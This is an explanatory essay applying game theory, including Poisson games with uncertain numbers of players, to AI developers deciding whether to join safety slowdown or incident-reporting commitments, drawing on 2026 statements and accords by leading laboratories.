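# Equilibrium selection in coalitions of AI developers whose membership is uncertain

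## The choice facing an AI developer asked to join a safety commitment

Equilibrium selection is the problem of predicting which outcome will occur when a game has several, each of which would be stable once the players expected it. A joint safety commitment among AI developers can be a game of this kind. Suppose that every company or state project training the most capable models would accept a binding slowdown if enough of the others did too. Then all of them sign if each expects the rest to sign, but if each expects the rest to hold back, nobody signs, and no developer has made a mistake given what the others did. The problem gets harder when a developer does not know how many others exist, how many would sign or how many would keep their word. The economic theory of games with a random number of players fits this situation fairly well. Nobody seems to have published an application of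 it to AI developers, so the numerical examples involving developers are illustrations that apply the general theory to invented payoffs.

Some developers have described their own position in similar terms. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company were willing to pause. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes him as replying "I think so". He added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would not help unless the world agreed on at least some minimum standards.

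Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, spoke with Hassabis in a different session. He thought AI might surpass people at everything within a year or two, and wished it would take five to ten. But according to the World Economic Forum transcript, he said that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement for both sides to slow down would be very hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, only the competition between him and Hassabis would remain, and he was "very confident" that they could work that out.

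Amodei's and Hassabis's positions are a little further apart than some accounts suggest. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) says Amodei agreed with Hassabis on the conditional pause, but Chang asked only Hassabis about that. The words it quotes from Amodei, "I would prefer that", were a reply to a moderator's hope that progress would take longer. It is also unclear who said them. The Forum's machine-made transcript attributes the line to Hassabis, while Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* attributes it to Amodei.

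In a newsletter quoted by New Savanna, Robert Wright remarked that a promise to pause if everyone else does is easy to make when no one expects everyone else to. That seems right, and it is a reason to look at what developers have signed.

### What developers signed in 2026

In late July, employees of frontier AI companies (those building the most advanced models) signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development deliberately. An early copy lists 1,171 names, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that the count had passed 1,300 by September. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety (Fortune, 2026). The statement does not bind any company, but John Schulman, chief scientist of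 the start-up Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helps to establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Such knowledge matters to a developer whose decision depends on what it expects of others.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, but their commitments were narrower. That month, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Anthropic had committed to one of the essay's three steps, admitting outside evaluators to work inside the company. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, pledged to match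 it. The other two steps were coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries, which no company can carry out alone. Huamani and Chan (2026) noted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that their proposals depend on mutual collaboration and, to some extent, on government regulation.

The nearest thing to a coalition with a membership list is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, signed by the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the other three. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists executives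 who attended the meeting but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon. The accord is a coalition for auditing rather than pacing, since it doesn't limit the speed of development, as Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

No seventh signature or withdrawal seems to have been reported by early December. In mid-November the United States and nine partner countries signed a new declaration, but VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) describes an agreement on securing AI supply chains that does not address pace. A mechanism for the United States and China to warn each other of serious AI incidents was not yet operational. On 30 November the heads of the laboratories spoke up again. Amodei called for legislation, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI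 may exceed human intelligence, and Hassabis backed a British call for a global pact. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that eleven weeks had passed since Amodei's first essay without new laws or real enforcement.

### Three things a developer does not know

A developer weighing a pacing commitment does not know for certain which other developers exist. Some are new, such as Humans&, a laboratory founded by former Anthropic, Google and xAI researchers, which Transformer reported in January had raised $480 million. Others may be secret, belong to a state, or not have started yet. Rivals may also fail to recognise a known company as a player, because the models it uses internally may be well ahead of those it sells. It is also unclear how small a developer can be and still count. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council,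 attacked Amodei's plan as a set of rules that giants can afford and start-ups cannot, and said it would not work at all for a "long tail" of small custom models. Safety advocates have long worried about small models too, according to Ya Libnan, particularly ones that anybody can download and modify. The number of players may be in the hundreds if small models matter, or five or six if only the largest training runs do.

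A developer may know who its rivals are without knowing which of them would sign. Microsoft's Nadella was present on 29 September and did not sign, yet two months later the head of the company's AI business said that there was "no path forward without regulation". Microsoft may prefer law to voluntary pledges, or the two facts may be unrelated, and neither outsiders nor rivals can tell which. Signatories also leave their companies. Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia, and by November VOA was calling him the company's former chief executive.

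A developer may also doubt that the others will comply. The accord sets no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that its text doesn't specify who will choose the external auditors or what standards they will apply. Even a sincere slowdown can be hard for outsiders to judge. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was postponing the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, but according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledged in the notes to his essay that smaller-scale internal research was continuing. Amodei concluded that only a legal mandate can ensure that everybody complies. Anthropic's delay also shows that a developer will sometimes slow down a little without waiting for others, which the simple game below leaves out.

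For a developer deciding whether to join, these three doubts all create uncertainty about how many others will keep to the commitment, but they call for different remedies. Registering large training runs would help with unknown developers, and audits would help with cheating. Doubt about who will sign is odder, because the developers trying to predict who will sign are also the ones deciding whether to sign. This doubt can persist even when every developer knows every fact about every other, which is easiest to see in a case without the other two doubts.

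### The game when everyone knows who is playing

Suppose there are five AI developers, each knows there are exactly five, and any that joins the safety commitment complies with it. Each developer chooses whether to join or to stay out and keep its own pace, without seeing the others' choices. Staying out gives a certain payoff of 0.6. Joining gives a payoff of 1 if at least three of the other four join, and 0 if fewer do, because the developer has then slowed down while too many rivals have not.

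| | Fewer than three others join | Three or four others join |
|---|---|---|
| Join | 0 | 1 |
| Stay out | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. "All join" is an equilibrium because every developer gets 1 and would get only 0.6 by leaving. "All stay out" is another because every developer gets 0.6 and would get 0 by joining alone. If the developers don't randomize, there are no other equilibria. With exactly four members, the fifth developer would gain by joining, since its payoff would rise from 0.6 to 1. With three or fewer, each member is joined by at most two others, so it gets 0 and would do better to leave.

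There is a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies. A mixed strategy is a rule that picks an action at random with fixed probabilities. Let every developer join with probability *q*. A developer is willing to randomise only if both actions pay it the same on average, which here requires that the chance of at least three others joining be exactly 0.6:

4*q*³(1 − *q*) + *q*⁴ = 0.6

The solution is *q* ≈ 0.67. Each developer then expects a payoff of 0.6, no more than if all of them stayed out, and a coalition of four or five forms only about 47 percent of the time. The equilibrium is also fragile, because developers strictly prefer to join if they believe the others are slightly more likely to join than this, and strictly prefer to stay out if they believe the others are slightly less likely to.

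A developer should join if it thinks the probability that enough others will join is above 0.6, and stay out if it thinks the probability is below that. The 0.6 threshold measures how much a developer keeps by staying out. The more profitable staying out is, the more confident a developer must be that enough others will join before it signs.

The table describes a coordination game, although press coverage usually calls the developers' position a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. The table would become one if the payoff from staying out rose to 1.2 whenever at least three others join, say because a lone racer would capture the market. "All join" would then no longer be an equilibrium, and the only one left would be for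 everyone to stay out. A developer that sincerely says it would pause if all the others paused is not in a prisoner's dilemma. Which game the developers are in depends on how dangerous they think the race is. In the two-firm model of Fudenberg and Koh, when the risk of disaster is low relative to the profit from pressing on, a firm prefers to keep developing whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. Only the second case is a coordination problem, and developers may disagree about whether they have reached it.

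Economists call actions strategic complements when each player finds the action more attractive the more others take it, as with joining in the table above. Joining may also have this property for reasons other than shared danger. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei describing how he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Amodei says those companies then became much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a developer that lags behind its rivals' safety practices has more trouble hiring, and the trouble grows as more rivals adopt them. If joining is instead a strategic substitute, it becomes less attractive as more others join, because a developer that already benefits from others' safety efforts has less reason to contribute its own.

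When a game has several equilibria, the definition of Nash equilibrium does not determine which one will occur. Equilibrium selection means giving a reasoned way to pick one, and here the obvious ways give different answers. "All join" is better for every developer, which is a reason to expect it. But a developer with no idea what the others will do would give the coalition an even chance of reaching the required size. It would then earn only 0.5 on average by joining, so it would stay out.

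### How many join, and which ones

In the slowdown game, the open question is whether all five developers join or none do. With a different commitment, the question can be which developer joins. Suppose the commitment is to build and run a shared system for reporting dangerous AI incidents, and one such system protects all five developers. Protection is worth 1 to each of them. Running the system lowers a joining developer's payoff by 0.4, so a developer that joins gets 0.6 and the others get 1. If nobody joins, everyone gets 0.

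Joining is now a strategic substitute. In every equilibrium without randomisation, exactly one developer joins, because if none joined, a developer would gain by joining, and if two joined, either would gain by leaving. There are five such equilibria, one for each developer that might join, and each developer would prefer that another joined.

The developers could resolve this by agreement, or by convention if, say, everyone expects the largest company to do it. Both require that they can tell one another apart and know who is on the list. Otherwise, the best they can do is all follow the same rule. Each joins with a probability *q* chosen so that the chance of at least one of the other four joining, 1 − (1 − *q*)⁴, is 0.6, which gives *q* ≈ 0.2. The drawback is that nobody builds the system about 32 percent of the time. The slowdown game does not change in the same way, because "everybody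 joins" and "everybody stays out" each already gave all five the same rule. When developers cannot tell who the others are, the question of which ones join therefore disappears, but the question of how many join can remain.

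## Random numbers of players and the shared strategy

In the examples so far, all five developers know that there are five of them. In *Population uncertainty and Poisson games* (1998), the economist Roger Myerson developed a theory of games in which the players don't know how many players there are. One of his examples is a large election, where a voter cannot know how many others will vote.

A game with population uncertainty, as Myerson calls it, has a finite list of types and a finite list of actions. A player's type describes whatever affects its choice, such as its costs and private information. Chance determines how many players of each type there are. Each player knows its own type and the probabilities of the possible numbers of players, but not the actual numbers. It picks an action, and its payoff depends on its type, its action, and how many other players pick each action, but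 not on who those players are.

A pacing commitment might involve three types of developer. Committed joiners always join, committed outsiders never do, and strategic developers choose whichever option they expect to benefit them more.

In a Poisson game, the total number of players follows a Poisson distribution, and each player's type is an independent draw with the same fixed probabilities. If the expected field size is *n*, the probability of exactly *m* players is

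P(m) = e⁻ⁿ nᵐ / m!

where e is about 2.718 and m! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to m. With an expected field of six developers, the chance of exactly six is 0.16, and five is just as likely. There is a 6 percent chance of two or fewer and an 8 percent chance of ten or more. The single number *n* fixes the whole distribution, which is one reason that De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni (2026), in *Group size as selection device*, give for using it.

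Poisson games also make it easy to split developers into groups. Suppose that each developer has a one-in-six chance of being a committed joiner, a one-in-six chance of being a committed outsider, and otherwise decides strategically. With *n* = 6, the decomposition property implies that the numbers of committed joiners, committed outsiders and strategic developers follow independent Poisson distributions with means 1, 1 and 4. If we instead group developers by what they do, the number that join and the number that stay out also follow independent Poisson distributions. Myerson calls this the independent-actions property.

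In a Poisson game, the number of developers who join is independent of the number who stay out. This is a bit surprising, because it isn't true when the number of players is fixed. If there are exactly six developers and four join, then two stayed out. But if the number of developers is Poisson with mean *n* = 6, and each joins with probability 2/3, an observer expects two outsiders whether they learn that none, four or ten have joined.

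The algebra is short. Let every developer join with probability *q*. To get exactly *a* joiners and *b* outsiders, there must be *a* + *b* developers, and *a* of them must join. The probability is

e⁻ⁿ nᵃ⁺ᵇ / (a + b)! × (a + b)! / (a! b!) × qᵃ (1 − q)ᵇ

The two copies of (a + b)! cancel. What remains splits into one factor that involves only *a* and another that involves only *b*:

[exp(−nq) (nq)ᵃ / a!] × [exp(−n(1 − q)) (n(1 − q))ᵇ / b!]

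These are the Poisson probabilities for means *nq* and *n*(1 − *q*), so a developer that worries about both too few members and too many holdouts can calculate the two probabilities separately and multiply them.

### What a developer can infer from being in the game

A developer deciding whether to join already knows that it is in the field. This is evidence that the field is large, because large fields contain more developers than small ones.

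Suppose there are either three developers or nine, with equal probability, and no developer has any evidence of which. An outside observer expects six developers. In a hundred repetitions, about fifty would have three developers each, or 150 in all, and about fifty would have nine each, or 450 in all. Three quarters of the developers would therefore be in a group of nine. A developer should put the probability of nine at 0.75, not 0.5, and expect 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 8 = 6.5 others.

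Igal Milchtaich, in *Random-Player Games* (2004), gives the general rule. Multiply the prior probability of each field size by the size itself, then rescale:

P(m − 1 others) = m × P(m players in total) / n

A participant therefore expects *n* − 1 other players, plus the variance of the number of players divided by *n*. The less predictable the number of players, the more others a participant should expect. The four invented examples below all have a mean of six developers.

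| How the number of developers comes about | Variance | Others a participant expects | Chance of at least six others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly six | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Eight named candidates, each present with probability 0.75 | 1.5 | 5.25 | 0.44 |
| Poisson | 6 | 6 | 0.55 |
| Three or nine, with equal chance | 9 | 6.5 | 0.75 |

The row with eight candidates is easy to check without the formula. A participant faces seven other candidates, each present with probability 0.75, so it expects 7 × 0.75 = 5.25 of them to be present.

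These differences can change a developer's decision. Suppose joining a commitment is worth 1 if at least six others join and 0 otherwise, while staying out is worth 0.6. A developer who is sure that every other developer in existence will join should join only if the chance of at least six others is above 0.6, which is true only in the last row. An analyst who forgot to adjust for participation would put that chance at 0.5 and predict that the developer stays out.

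Milchtaich uses a more extreme case to show why the usual models of incomplete information need to be changed. There is either a single player or one million identical players, with equal probability. In a standard model, a player's belief that others exist must match the prior of 0.5. But for any one player, the odds that it is not alone are a million to one. Milchtaich attributes the error to the fact that standard models assign every player a belief in every possible state of the world, including states in which that player does not exist.

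The inference is weaker for a developer that would have existed anyway. In the earlier example of three or nine developers, suppose the same three incumbents are always present, while six entrants appear together or not at all. An incumbent learns nothing from its own existence, so it still assigns a probability of 0.5 to nine developers and expects five others. An entrant knows there are nine developers, so it expects eight others. On average, the field has as many entrants as incumbents, so the average of their expectations is 6.5, as before. The rule therefore gives the right belief only for a developer that cannot tell which role it has.

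Google or OpenAI would presumably be in the game whether the field was small or large, so a company like that should infer little from its own participation about how many others are playing. A start-up that got funding and chips more easily than it expected has better reason to think that others did too.

In the Poisson row, the participant expects six other developers, and the outside observer expects six in total. The two counts have the same distribution, not just the same mean, a property called environmental equivalence. Participation is still informative, because the participant expects seven developers including itself, while the observer expects six. This upward revision exactly offsets the participant's leaving itself out when it counts the others.

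Only the Poisson distribution has this property. If the number of others has the same distribution as the prior number of players, Milchtaich's rule requires that P(m − 1) = m × P(m) / n for every *m*, so P(m) = (n / m) × P(m − 1). Applying this repeatedly from P(0) gives P(m) = (nᵐ / m!) × P(0), and the probabilities add up to 1 only if P(0) = e⁻ⁿ, which gives the Poisson formula. Glazer and Hassin's pioneering model of customers who choose when to join a queue assumes a Poisson number of customers. Haviv and Ravner (2021), in *A survey of queueing systems with strategic timing of arrivals*, point out that a customer in that model believes the number of other customers follows the original Poisson distribution.

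This lets an analyst use one distribution for every player. In other games with a random number of players, the analyst may have to work out separately what each type of player believes about the others.

### Writing a strategy as a distribution

A developer's choice may depend on private information, called its type, such as how much it would lose from a slowdown. The obvious way to write a strategy is as a rule that gives each type a probability of joining. In *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information*, Milgrom and Weber (1985) instead write it as a joint probability distribution over types and actions. Its marginal distribution over types need only match the known distribution of types.

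Take a developer whose cost of slowing down is low or high with equal probability. It always joins if its cost is low, and joins with probability 0.2 if its cost is high. The distributional strategy is this table:

| | Join | Stay out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| High cost | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The developer cannot choose its own cost, so both row totals on the right must be 0.5 whatever it does. Dividing each entry by its row total recovers the rule, as in 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2.

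So the table contains the same information as the rule. Milgrom and Weber wanted to emphasise the empirical predictions of game theory, and a table like this is close to what an observer would compile after watching many developers and learning their costs. It also has technical advantages when there are infinitely many types, and they used it to prove that equilibria exist in a large class of games. But the notation isn't essential, and *Generalized Equilibrium Results for Games with Incomplete Information* later improved on their existence theorem using the more traditional kind of rule.

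Myerson (2000), in *Large Poisson games*, cites Milgrom and Weber and proves that equilibria exist in Poisson games with a finite number of actions and a compact set of types. Roughly, this allows costs to take any value between a minimum and a maximum, instead of just two values. In a Poisson game, each entry in the table multiplied by the expected field size is the expected number of developers of that type taking that action. With *n* = 6, the table above gives averages of three low-cost joiners, 0.6 high-cost joiners and 2.4 high-cost outsiders. The actual numbers are independent Poisson variables with those means.

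Milchtaich builds this multiplication into his definition, so his distributional strategies add up to the expected number of players of each type, whereas Milgrom and Weber's add up to 1. He uses them because a single table describes how a random population behaves. He proves that if players choose independently, the table determines the probability of every combination of actions.

Writing one table for all players does not by itself make them behave alike. In a game with named players, each player can have its own table. Developer A might follow the table above, while developer B joins only when its cost is low. Milchtaich's framework represents an ordinary game with a fixed list of players by giving each player a separate set of types, so that "developer A with a low cost" and "developer B with a low cost" are different types. One large table then contains a separate block for each player,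 and the blocks can differ in any way.

### Why players of one type share a strategy

Myerson wrote that "population uncertainty forces us to treat players symmetrically in our game-theoretic analysis," a sentence that later papers such as *Identity-Compatible Auctions* (2025) still quote. De Sinopoli and colleagues explain why. In a Poisson game, a player knows which types the others might have, but not who they are. Two players of the same type have no commonly known feature that would lead anyone to expect them to act differently from each other, so the analyst must assign them the same strategy.

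*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) models hackers who choose between an open and a closed computer system. It assumes a Poisson number of hackers and considers only symmetric equilibria, on the grounds that a hacker who doesn't know who else is playing cannot distinguish the others. This argument depends on what the hackers know and has little to do with the shape of the distribution. The paper's results also hold for other distributions, as long as the main steps of the proof still work.

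Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Christoph Kuzmics explain identification in games with a fixed number of players by imagining an adviser who receives a description of a game and has to tell a client what to do. The adviser may call the client player 1, but the label is arbitrary. Something in the game might still identify the client, for instance as the only player who could lose money. If nothing in the game identifies the client, the players are symmetric. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics warn that this idea has many hidden subtleties, and most of their paper is about when players and strategies count as symmetric.

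Symmetric players can act differently in equilibrium. Haviv and Ravner describe two identical customers who both want to avoid waiting at a counter that admits people between an opening and a closing time. If this period is long enough compared with the average service time, there is an equilibrium in which one customer comes at opening and the other just before closing, and a second with the roles reversed. Each is stable once the customers know who is to come early, but to know that they need a way to refer to each other. When the period is somewhat longer, there is also an equilibrium in which both randomise in the same way, which two strangers could play without any prior understanding. For this reason, Haviv and Ravner call symmetric equilibrium natural for large, anonymous populations.

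An analyst can assign the same strategy to all start-ups of one type even though two of them may well act differently in practice. One might have a cautious founder, for example, whose caution has no effect on the company's payoffs. Rivals who cannot see this difference can only forecast how start-ups of that type behave on average. If a third of them always join and the rest never do, then to a rival it is as if each joined with probability 1/3.

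Myerson proved that the equilibria of Poisson games are invariant under payoff-irrelevant type splitting, which means dividing a type's players into subtypes that differ only in ways that don't affect anybody's payoff. Suppose every strategic developer privately draws a red label with probability 1/3 and a blue label otherwise, and the analyst lets the two groups follow different strategies: all red developers join and all blue ones stay out. If the expected number of strategic developers is six, the number of joiners is Poisson with mean 2, as it would be if there were no labels and everyone joined with probability 1/3.

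The labels do not create new incentives either. By environmental equivalence, a red developer and a blue developer expect the same distribution of joiners among the others, so joining is worth the same to both. They can therefore act differently in equilibrium only if both are indifferent, and then the unlabelled game already has an equilibrium with the same average behaviour.

By contrast, a game might have exactly two developers, one red and one blue, who both know this. If red joins and blue does not, blue faces one joiner and red faces none. In a game like the incident-reporting example, where one member is enough, this difference means that neither has a reason to switch. Outside Poisson games, a label can also give a developer information about the other developers, as the label "entrant" did above. An entrant and an incumbent with identical payoffs may then have good reasons to choose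 differently.

Whether a shared strategy leaves one equilibrium or several depends on the payoffs.

### Developers that have names

The argument for symmetry fits the best-known AI developers badly. Six companies signed the White House accord, and each can form separate expectations about the other five. They also differ visibly. For example, Nvidia sells chips to the rest, and Google can pay for research with advertising revenue. They could therefore settle the incident-reporting game by leaving the work to the largest company.

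Knowing each other's names makes it possible for players to take different roles, but doesn't make it likely. In the queueing example, two customers who know each other's names still have to settle who comes early, and both want to, because the early customer never has to wait. Companies would have to settle their roles too. If they have no way to do so, a symmetric equilibrium may still be a fair guess about how they behave, but it would depend on the analyst's assumption about what they expect and would no longer follow from what they know.

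Anonymity is a much better description of developers that the leading companies have not heard of. A company that knows only that some start-ups may be raising money for large training runs cannot expect one of them to join and another to refuse. The same is true of secret projects, although much depends on how finely the analyst divides developers into types. A government laboratory and a private start-up are different types if everybody knows that such laboratories might exist and would have different interests. The two types can then follow different strategies, and a laboratory has to share a strategy only with other laboratories. If the division is so fine that every developer is its own type, the symmetry requirement no longer restricts anything. It is therefore useful to ask which differences between developers are common knowledge.

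Milchtaich finds that a referee who recommends strategies to the players can do very little when the set of players is random. This suggests that a government or other mediator could do little to break the symmetry by telling each developer what to do. There is no player 1 or player 2 to address, so the referee presumably has to give everyone the same recommendation, and any recommendation that everyone is willing to follow is already an equilibrium of the game without a referee.

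A mediator who first asks the players to report in can do more, but then depends on those reports to learn how many players exist. Milchtaich points out that the players must have no incentive to conceal themselves, a condition that doesn't arise when the list of players is fixed. A player that reports proves that it exists, but the mediator can't tell a player that stays hidden from one that doesn't exist. This suggests that a voluntary register of AI developers would work well for companies that are happy to be on it but would miss secret projects. A register with inspections, or one based on records of chip sales, would not depend on reports in the same way.

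Registers could also differ in what they publish. *Identity-Compatible Auctions* distinguishes "lit" games, in which all players learn how many there are, from "dark" games, in which they do not. Publishing the number of large training runs, without names, would turn a dark game into a lit one. Developers could then choose differently in a field of four than in a field of nine, and they would no longer need to infer anything from their own participation. They still could not tell one another apart, so all developers of one type would follow the same strategy for each count. Asymmetric outcomes would be possible only if the register also published names.

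### How close a list of names comes to a Poisson game

The Poisson distribution also conflicts mathematically with naming the potential players. Milchtaich considers a list of potential players numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each of whom takes part at most once. He proves that if there is no upper limit on how many of them take part, the participants cannot all have the same beliefs about the number of others. A Poisson distribution has no upper limit, so for all participants to hold the beliefs that a Poisson game gives them, the pool of potential players must be so large that each one has zero probability of taking part.

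No real list of developers is like that, so the question is how close one can get. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues, 2021) studies games with known candidates, called Bernoulli players, each of whom is present with some probability, independently of the rest. The main application is traffic, where the population of drivers may be known but which of them are on the road at a given moment is random.

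When players' identities are known, a game can have many equilibria. Cominetti and colleagues begin with two identical roads and a fixed number of drivers, all of them present. In the symmetric equilibrium, every driver picks a road at random with equal chances. In other equilibria, half the drivers always take the upper road and half the lower one, or some drivers have fixed habits while the rest randomise. They then let the number of candidate drivers grow while each one's chance of being present shrinks towards zero. In every equilibrium, the distribution of the number of drivers on each road approaches a Poisson distribution, and the means correspond to an equilibrium of a Poisson game. This holds even if some drivers are more likely to be present than others. They also prove a general convergence result for games unrelated to congestion, and offer it as a justification for Poisson games,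 which Myerson had derived from axioms.

An example shows why names stop mattering. Two lists of developers each have an expected field of six. One has eight candidates, each present with probability 0.75, and the other has sixty, each present with probability 0.1. The table gives the chance that nobody joins under two patterns of behaviour for each list. In the first pattern, half the developers always join when they are present and the other half never do. In the second, every developer who is present joins with probability 0.5. The expected number of joiners is three in all four cases.

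| | Half the names always join, half never | Everyone joins with probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight candidates, each present with probability 0.75 | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Sixty candidates, each present with probability 0.1 | 4.2% | 4.6% |

In a Poisson game, the chance that nobody joins is 5.0 percent. With sixty candidates, the chance is close to that whether everyone randomises or the roles are fixed. With eight, it is about six times as high when everyone randomises as when the roles are fixed, and the Poisson figure is about double the one for randomising.

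Developers' incentives also converge as the list grows. Suppose the roles are fixed. On the list of eight, a developer that always joins expects 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 others to join, while one that never joins expects 4 × 0.75 = 3, a difference large enough to give them different reasons for acting. On the list of sixty, they expect 2.9 and 3, so their positions are nearly the same. In a Poisson game, both expect exactly three.

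The Poisson model is thus a good approximation when there are many possible developers and each is unlikely to be present, but a poor one for a few companies that almost certainly exist. When six developers are expected, it gives a 15 percent chance of more than eight, which is impossible if there are only eight candidates. It also understates how predictable the size of such a small field is. Five, six or seven developers are present 79 percent of the time with the list of eight, compared with 48 percent with the list of sixty and 46 percent under the Poisson distribution.

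By this standard, the Poisson model suits start-ups that might enter the race fairly well. Developers may be unable to identify secret state projects, so the argument for a shared strategy applies to them too. But only a few states could pay for such a project, and each might have a sizeable chance of running one, in which case a Poisson distribution would fit the number of projects poorly.

Entry may also not be independent, since many start-ups appear at once when investors are enthusiastic and chips are plentiful. Myerson's extended Poisson games allow for this. In these games, the number of players follows a Poisson distribution whose mean depends on a random state of the world. Suppose the mean is nine in a boom and three in a slump, and the two are equally likely. The overall mean is again six. But a participant that cannot see which state it is in should think a boom is three times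 as likely as a slump, and expect 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 3 = 7.5 others. Environmental equivalence now holds only within each state.

The most realistic simple model of AI developers probably combines known companies with a random number of unknown entrants. Suppose there are five companies that everybody knows and a Poisson number of entrants with mean 1. A known company then expects five others, namely the remaining four known companies and an average of one entrant. An entrant expects six others, because it counts all five known companies and its own presence does not reduce the number of other entrants it expects. Known companies and entrants therefore hold different beliefs about how many others there are, even if their payoffs are the same. Milchtaich's framework includes games of this kind, and he proves that any game with a finite number of types and actions has at least one equilibrium,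 possibly one in which players randomise.

In this mixture, entrants of the same type must share a strategy, but each known company can have its own. A single known company can be enough to change the outcome. In the incident-reporting game, the largest known company might always build the system, and everyone else, including any entrants, would then do best to rely on it. This equilibrium holds however many entrants there are, because everyone knows that the company exists. In a fully Poisson game, no developer could count on any particular other developer being there to build the system.

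## Coalitions whose benefits reach outsiders

Uncertainty about whether any particular developer will join matters most for commitments that also protect those who did not sign. Everyone would like such a coalition to exist but would prefer that others contribute to it. Economists study this problem as the private provision of a discrete public good. The good is discrete because a group gets all of it or none, and public because people benefit whether or not they contributed.

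Suppose every developer gains 1 if at least *w* developers join a coalition, and each developer that joins loses *c* = 0.2. The figures for developers below come from solving the game with these invented payoffs, not from industry data or a published study.

A developer's choice affects whether the coalition forms only if exactly *w* − 1 others join. In that case economists call the developer pivotal. With fewer joiners the coalition fails anyway, and with more it forms anyway. If *X* is the number of other developers that join, the gain from joining rather than staying out is therefore

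P(X = w − 1) − c

In a Poisson game where each developer joins with probability *q*, a developer believes that the number of others who join, *X*, follows a Poisson distribution with mean *L* = *nq*. By environmental equivalence, an outside observer assigns the same distribution to the total number of joiners. Developers are willing to randomise only if the gain from joining is zero, so finding the equilibria mostly means finding the values of *L* at which a developer is pivotal with probability 0.2.

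### When one member is enough

In the incident-reporting example with six named developers and the lower cost of 0.2, any one developer can still build the system alone, which gives six equilibria. In the others, two or more developers randomise over whether to join and any remaining developers stay out. Each possible group of one to six developers has exactly one equilibrium in which only its members join with positive probability, so there are 63 in total.

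In only one of the 63 equilibria do all six developers follow the same strategy, each joining with probability *q*. The chance that none of the other five joins must then be 0.2, so (1 − *q*)⁵ = 0.2 and *q* ≈ 0.275. Nobody builds the system about 14 percent of the time.

In a Poisson game with *n* = 6, all developers must use the same strategy, and the chance that no other developer joins is e⁻ᴸ. The only equilibrium is where this chance equals 0.2, at *L* = ln 5 ≈ 1.61, or *q* ≈ 0.268. A developer would gain 0.8 by joining if nobody else joined, and almost 0.2 by leaving if everybody joined. Between these extremes e⁻ᴸ falls steadily as *L* rises, so it equals 0.2 only once.

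When anonymous developers share a strategy, nobody builds the system 20 percent of the time, exactly one developer builds it 32 percent of the time, and two or more build it 48 percent of the time. Each developer's expected payoff is 0.8, the same as if it built the system itself. When six named developers leave the work to one of them, that developer also gets 0.8, but the other five get 1. Anonymous developers get none of this extra benefit, because the risk that nobody builds the system exactly offsets the chance of a free ride.

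Raising the expected number of developers from six to 60 would not lower the chance of failure, because each would join a tenth as often and *L* would still be 1.61. The chance of failure equals *c* whenever *n* is at least 1.61. If *n* is smaller, every developer joins, and the system lacks a builder only when there are no developers.

### When two members are needed

Now suppose that incident reports are useful only if at least two developers pool them. A developer is pivotal if exactly one other joins, which has probability *L*e⁻ᴸ. This probability rises from zero at *L* = 0 to 1/e ≈ 0.368 at *L* = 1, then falls back towards zero. A developer therefore has little reason to join if it expects either very few or many others to join. Joining is a strategic complement when *L* is below 1 and a strategic substitute when it is above 1.

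The equation *L*e⁻ᴸ = 0.2 has two solutions, each an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium nobody joins, since a lone joiner would lose 0.2 and gain nothing. The coalition forms if at least two join, which has probability 1 − e⁻ᴸ(1 + *L*).

| Equilibrium | Expected number of joiners (*L*) | Joining probability when *n* = 6 | Chance that the coalition forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody joins | 0 | 0 | 0 |
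| Low participation | 0.259 | 0.043 | 0.03 |
| High participation | 2.543 | 0.424 | 0.72 |

So a shared strategy does not guarantee a single prediction, even though all the developers rank the rows in the same order.

An expected field of six developers allows both positive solutions. If *n* were 2, the average number of joiners could not reach 2.543. In the third equilibrium, every developer would instead join, because each would still be pivotal with probability 2e⁻² ≈ 0.27. The coalition would form 59 percent of the time and fail only when there were too few developers.

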